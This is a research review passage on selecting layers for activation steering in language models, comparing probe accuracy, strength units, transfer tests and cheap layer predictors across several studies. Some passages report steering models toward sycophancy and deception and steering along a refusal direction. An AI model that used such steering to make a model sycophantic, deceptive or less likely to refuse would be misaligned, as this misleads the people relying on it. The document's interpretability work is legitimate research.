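The full grid shows that the layer-20 vector is the best of the three when injected at layer 8 or 14, but that layer 20 is a poor place to inject any of them. A sweep that injects each vector only at the layer it came from measures just the diagonal of the grid (10%, 45% and 10%), which makes the layer-20 vector look poor.

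### Matching the strength across layers

The residual stream vector gets longer with depth, so one option is to measure steering strength as a fraction of its length. Wang and colleagues add $\alpha \lVert h \rVert v$, where $h$ is the activation at that token and $v$ is a unit direction. With their main setting of $\alpha = 0.12$, the added vector is 12% as long as $h$ at every layer.

Bajwa and Poesio instead scale each direction to the distance between the two classes, so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it.

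The two units can rank layers differently. Suppose the stream has a length of 50 at layer 5 and 200 at layer 25, and the class averages are 5 apart at layer 5 and 60 at layer 25. A vector 12% as long as the stream covers 1.2 times the distance between the classes at layer 5 but only 0.4 times that distance at layer 25, so it shifts the concept much less at the later layer.

Strength can also be matched by its side effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions at whatever strength produces the same average change in the model's predictions on neutral text:

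$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is a set of neutral sentences, $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Using the same budget at every layer could make layers comparable by preventing one from appearing to steer best only because an injection there disturbs the model more. The paper cautions, however, that equal disruption on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on the task.

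Coherence still needs to be measured, whichever of these units is used. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards sycophancy on maths questions, a difference-of-means vector at strength 1 raised judged sycophancy from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, but judged coherence was only 4.2, compared with 9.2 at half that strength. The steering would have looked successful from the sycophancy score alone.

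### Moving one vector between layers

Each row of the grid is a transfer test, which takes a vector found at one layer and injects it at many layers. Rimsky and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in their work on contrastive activation addition, a method that steers Llama 2 chat models with difference-of-means vectors from paired multiple-choice answers.

The result of steering with a transferred vector is most informative when compared with the result of using each layer's own vector at the same strength. If the transferred vector works about as well, the later components respond to the same direction at both layers. If it fails where the layer's own vector succeeds, the useful direction has probably changed between the two layers. If both fail, the injection layer itself may be the problem.

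Comparing the vectors' directions cannot replace this test, because a low cosine similarity does not show that a transferred vector will fail. Henry found that concept directions often change a great deal with depth, and Sinii and colleagues found that a vector injected at layer 4 soon stops resembling the vectors trained for later layers. But Cheng and colleagues found that quite dissimilar refusal vectors acted through mostly the same connections.

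Researchers also differ in how they steer several layers at once. Bajwa and Poesio give each layer its own direction. They note that Marks and Tegmark, whose study of truthfulness they build on, used the same vector at every layer. A transfer test would show whether this choice matters for a given concept.

A feature's vector may steer successfully when added at an earlier layer, but as with any additive steering, this is little evidence of where the feature originates, because the model itself may never write the feature at that layer.

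### Three models in which the peaks differ

Wang and colleagues compared probing and steering in three omni-modal models, which process text, sound and images in one residual stream. They steered one layer at a time towards joy, anger or sadness and used a separate classifier to rate the emotion in the generated text. The sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni alone used 16,800 generated answers. The table gives the layers, counted from 0, with their relative depth in brackets, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last.

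| Model | Layers | Best probing layer | Best steering layer | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best layers for probing ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 of the model's depth, while the best layers for steering ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues conclude that middle-to-late layers are a stable place to steer across models, and that choosing the steering layer by probe accuracy is a mistake.

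The first conclusion rests on three depths, and three depths chosen at random would fall within a range this narrow about 17% of the time. MiniCPM is also a doubtful case, because injecting joy at four of its layers, including three in or close to this range, had no detectable effect (the probability of joy rose by 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.122).

The second conclusion has better support, but the headline figure exaggerates it. The paper reports that steering in the right place was about 26 times stronger than steering at the best probing layer. In Qwen, injecting joy at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the probability of joy by 0.549, while injecting it at layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. This comparison changes both the position and the number of injections. Injecting joy at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.152, about 7 times the effect at layer 27,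 though the interval just includes zero. Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 therefore accounts for about a quarter of the difference, and using four layers accounts for the rest. Both ratios are also unstable because the effect at layer 27 is close to zero.

Layer 27 was a bad choice for steering, since the joy vector did no better there than a random one. But layer 27 is the model's last layer, so this is the least favourable case for steering at the layer where probing works best.

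The preregistered test was also lenient. Wang and colleagues counted a mismatch if either the correlation between the two curves was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models qualified only because of the distance between their peaks. Their correlations were all at least 0.30, so layers that probed better also tended to steer somewhat better.

### Why the best probing layer is hard to pin down

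The layer where probe accuracy peaks means little when accuracy is nearly flat around it. In Qwen, probe accuracy peaked seven layers after steering did, but it had already reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, where steering peaked. Picking the earliest layer within 5% of the best accuracy would have given layer 20 and left no gap.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that probing performance barely changed over much of the depth. When performance is that flat, a new sample of texts could easily move the peak by many layers, so the same problem is likely elsewhere.

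The paper mainly compares directions, not layers. It builds a series of directions from a discriminant, which accounts for variation within each class, to the difference of means, and tests which ones work best for probing and which for steering. It repeats this for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions.

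The best direction for reading a feature thus differs from the best direction for steering it, even at the same layer. Wang and colleagues used a trained probe for the reading curve and a modified difference of means for the steering curve, so some of the gap between the curves' peaks may come from using different directions rather than from a difference between layers.

Bajwa and Poesio used difference-of-means directions for both the detection and steering sweeps. In their 32-layer model, deception was easiest to detect at layer 12 and easiest to steer from layers 11 to 15. High-stakes situations were easiest to detect at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but both were easiest to steer from layers 6 to 10. The best layers for detection and steering can therefore differ even with one method, but the gap varies between concepts in the same model.

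### Mixed results in speech and diffusion models

Results from speech recognition are less consistent. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three speech models that make more transcription errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They tried to reduce the errors for one group by steering the model's activations for that group towards its activations for a group with fewer errors. They correlated each layer's probe accuracy with the largest reduction in errors from steering at that layer.

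For age in the model HuBERT, the rank correlation was 0.64 on one set of recordings and 0.51 on another. On the first set, the probe worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. For sex in the model Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, with the probe best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. A second kind of steering vector for sex in Whisper gave a correlation of −0.29, which was not statistically significant. Probe accuracy was therefore a useful guide to where to steer only in some cases.

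The steering effects were very small, however. None of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a second test reduced the share of wrongly transcribed words by as much as 0.7 percentage points. Layer rankings based on such small differences are very noisy, which could hide a real relationship with probe accuracy.

One of their failures shows why a sweep should measure the behaviour itself. In the model Wav2Vec2, a vector intended to make men's recordings resemble women's raised the share of them that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to nearly 100%, but the error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. A sweep scored by a later layer's probe would have ranked this result among the best.

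Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (*Steering Without Breaking*, 2026) tested diffusion language models, which start from masked or corrupted text and refine all positions over many steps. Two of the models, MDLM and SEDD, share a 12-layer architecture and training data but have different training objectives. The researchers steered sentiment with SAE features in three layers at a time. For MDLM, the swing below is the difference in the percentage of positive texts between steering one way and steering the other.

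| Layers steered in MDLM | Swing in positive texts | Perplexity range | Probe accuracy in these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 74.2 points | 42–51 | 82.7–84.0% |
| 7 to 9 | 70.3 points | 40–49 | 84.0–84.7% |
| 8 to 10 | 62.1 points | 40–46 | 84.0–84.7% |
| 9 to 11 | 59.8 points | 40–43 | 84.0–84.4% |

Steering grew weaker with depth, while probe accuracy stayed nearly level. Zhou and colleagues call this a stark mismatch, though the probe accuracies differ by only two percentage points. They suggest that a vector has more effect when more blocks follow it. But the earlier injections also increased perplexity more, so part of their larger effect may come from disrupting the model more. Comparing layers at equal perplexity would control for this.

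In SEDD, the later layers were better for both reading and steering. Steering layers 8 to 10 gave a swing of 90.8 points, compared with 38.8 for layers 5 to 7, and probe accuracy was also higher in the later group. Having more blocks after the injection is therefore not enough to make a layer good for steering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast between the models to the training objective, which is plausible because it is the main difference between them, but this matched pair had only one model for each objective.

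They also describe a suggestive mismatch in LLaDA, a larger diffusion model with 32 layers. The SAE features with the clearest class difference were at layer 14, while steering was strongest at layer 26. However, a probe read the feature almost as well at layer 26 as at its best layer, with 98.0% accuracy compared with 98.1%.

### Predicting the layer from the model's output matrix

A full sweep requires many generated answers, so a cheap prediction of the best layer would be valuable. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes the Linear Accessibility Profile. Its main component uses the logit lens, a technique that treats a middle layer's stream as if it were the final one and converts it directly into next-token scores. With $W_U$ for the model's output matrix, the measure is

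$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(L) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(x_L^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big]$$

where $x_L^{(i)}$ is the stream on prompt $i$ and $t_i$ is the correct next token. It is the share of prompts on which the layer's stream already gives the right answer. Calculating it needs one ordinary run per prompt and no training, which Billa estimates is about 30 times cheaper than a sweep of a 32-layer model.

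If conversion to next-token scores is roughly linear, adding $d$ to the stream adds the scores that $d$ would produce alone. So a vector will raise the target token's probability if its own scores favour that token. Where the logit lens already recovers the answers, the differences between activations probably point towards the right tokens.

Billa tested this in Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of prompt, including sums, capitals and sequences such as the days of the week. At each layer, he added a difference-of-means vector for one answer to prompts with other answers and measured how much that answer's probability increased. Across the 26 layers, the rank correlation between $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and this increase was 0.72 to 0.87. Both $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and the increase tend to rise with depth, and controlling for layer number reduced the pooled correlation to 0.51. The next table compares the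 increases in probability from several ways of choosing the layer.

| Prompts | Best possible layer | Highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ | Always layer 24 | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not reported |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not reported |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

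The trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, so its best layer was largely arbitrary, and for sequences that layer was one where steering had almost no effect. Choosing the layer with $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ worked much better, but it clearly beat always steering at layer 24, the second to last, only for geography. That advantage depends on excluding the last layer, because $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ otherwise selects it for geography, and steering there achieves 0.1% of the best possible effect. The results for word changes and analogies are even less reliable, because Billa derived the vectors from only four examples of the target answer for word changes and three for analogies.

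The profile's other components are meant to explain failures. One is the gap between $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and the accuracy of a small neural network trained to correct the stream before the conversion. A large gap indicates that the layer contains the answer in a form that the output matrix cannot yet use. For sequences, the network was 91% accurate at layer 5, while $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ stayed at zero until layer 18.

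The remaining component measures how much a small random vector changes the final scores. It correlated negatively with steering success in all five tasks, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than that for $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$. The correlation for arithmetic was −0.99. Since this component does not involve the concept, much of what predicts a good layer in these tests may be depth or general stability.

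$A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is also an imperfect guide to whether a concept can be steered. Across 24 further pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia, its highest value tracked the strongest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. But for odd and even numbers in Gemma-2-2B, it reached 0.27 while steering had almost no effect. The vector's own scores ranked the target token below more than 13,000 others.

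The main limitation is that these tests involve raising the probability of a single next token. A vector added near the output can do this directly, so the tests favour late layers. In Billa's example of steering Gemma-2-2B from London to Paris, steering at layer 13 had no effect, while steering at layer 22 changed the answers. Refusal and deception have no single correct token, and several experiments have steered them from the middle of a model. For a test of refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa replaced $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Across eight layers, this measure had a correlation of 0.945 with how well steering worked, so a reading measure was a good predictor there, although both quantities again rose with depth.

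### Estimating or measuring the vector's effect

Another option is to estimate what a vector would do at each layer from gradients. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied attribution patching to candidate vectors for behaviours such as backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They generated reasoning on 500 tasks, had GPT-4o label the sentences that showed each behaviour, and computed a difference-of-means vector $u_L$ at every layer. They gave each vector the length of that layer's mean activation and estimated its effect just before the behaviour began:

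$$\Delta_L \approx u_L \cdot \nabla_{x_L} M$$

where $M$ is a measure of the model's output. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama-8B, the method selected layer 12 for all four behaviours. In a version based on Qwen-14B, it selected layer 29 for three behaviours and layer 24 for the other.

When Venhoff and colleagues steered at the selected layers on 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased behaviours such as backtracking, and subtracting the vectors reduced them. This shows that the layers were suitable, but not that they were the best available. Selecting layers also required judgement, as the researchers excluded some early layers whose high scores seemed to reflect the identity of particular words.

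The estimate relies on a gradient, which describes only small changes, but adding a vector as long as the mean activation is a very large change. The ranking also uses absolute values, so a layer where the vector strongly changes the output in an irrelevant way can score highly. Venhoff and colleagues describe the effect as a KL divergence, but the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions is at its minimum at the unsteered point, so its gradient there is zero. Anyone repeating the method with that comparison would need a different measure $M$, such as the logit of a word that typically begins the behaviour.

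Bajwa and Poesio measured the effect directly but avoided generating text. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered only the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. If $PD$ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the normalised indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE}_L = \frac{PD_{\text{steered}} - PD_{\text{absent}}}{PD_{\text{present}} - PD_{\text{absent}}}$$

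A value of 1 means steering changed the answer as much as replacing the transcript with one that shows the behaviour. They calculated this value for each layer on training data, added the values for every group of five neighbouring layers, and chose the group with the largest sum. They used a group rather than a single layer because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers.

Adding up the values assumes that the effects of injections at several layers are additive. Wang and colleagues tested 12 pairs of layers and found that the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in 8 pairs for joy and 7 for anger. For sadness, 6 pairs had a weaker effect than the best single layer. The group of layers with the largest sum may therefore not steer best.

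The more serious problem is that the model's answer to a question about a transcript may not reflect its own behaviour. For high-stakes situations, steering at strength 2 on unfamiliar conversations produced an effect of 1.34 by this measure, but the judged level in newly generated answers rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. In the incoherent sycophancy case, the measure was −0.92 although the judged sycophancy was close to its maximum. The measure may be a good way to choose a layer for changing how the model judges a text, but the evidence for using it to choose a layer for changing what the model writes is weak. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

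Wang and colleagues tried to combine reading and depth in one formula:

$$\text{steering effect} \propto \max(0,\; \text{probe accuracy} - \theta) \times \max(0,\; \text{layers remaining} - \tau)$$

The formula is based on the idea that steering requires a feature clear enough to read and enough remaining layers to respond to it. It predicted the best steering layer exactly in Qwen and within one layer in Phi-4, but missed by nine layers in MiniCPM. The two successes are weak evidence because $\theta$ and $\tau$ were fitted separately for each model to match a single layer number. The failure is more informative because the formula missed the best layer even with two adjustable constants.

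### What a good steering layer reveals about the signal

A steering effect that fades with depth may only mean that later layers no longer read from the steered tokens. Suppose that in a model that takes images, attention heads have copied everything the answer needs from the image tokens to the text tokens by layer 15. A vector added to the image tokens can then influence the answer at layer 10 but not at layer 20. A probe on the image tokens could remain perfectly accurate at layer 20, because the signal is still there. The same pattern appeared in text in *Deneb-Vritra*, where restoring the name tokens stopped helping once their information had moved to other tokens.

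This may also explain some of the early steering layers that Bajwa and Poesio found. They steered the transcript but read the answer at a later position, so the vector could affect the answer only through attention heads above the injection layer. If those heads had stopped copying information from the transcript by the middle of the model, steering high-stakes judgements would work better at layers 6 to 10 than at layer 20, even though layer 20 was best for detection. Repeating the late injection at the answer position would test this. If the vector works there, later layers can still use the signal but no longer copy it from the transcript.

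In the image example, steering works well at layer 10 because some attention head between layers 10 and 15 reads the image tokens after that point. The model may have written the feature at layer 3, at layer 9, or in the image encoder before the first layer, and the steering curve could look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires patching those earlier components.
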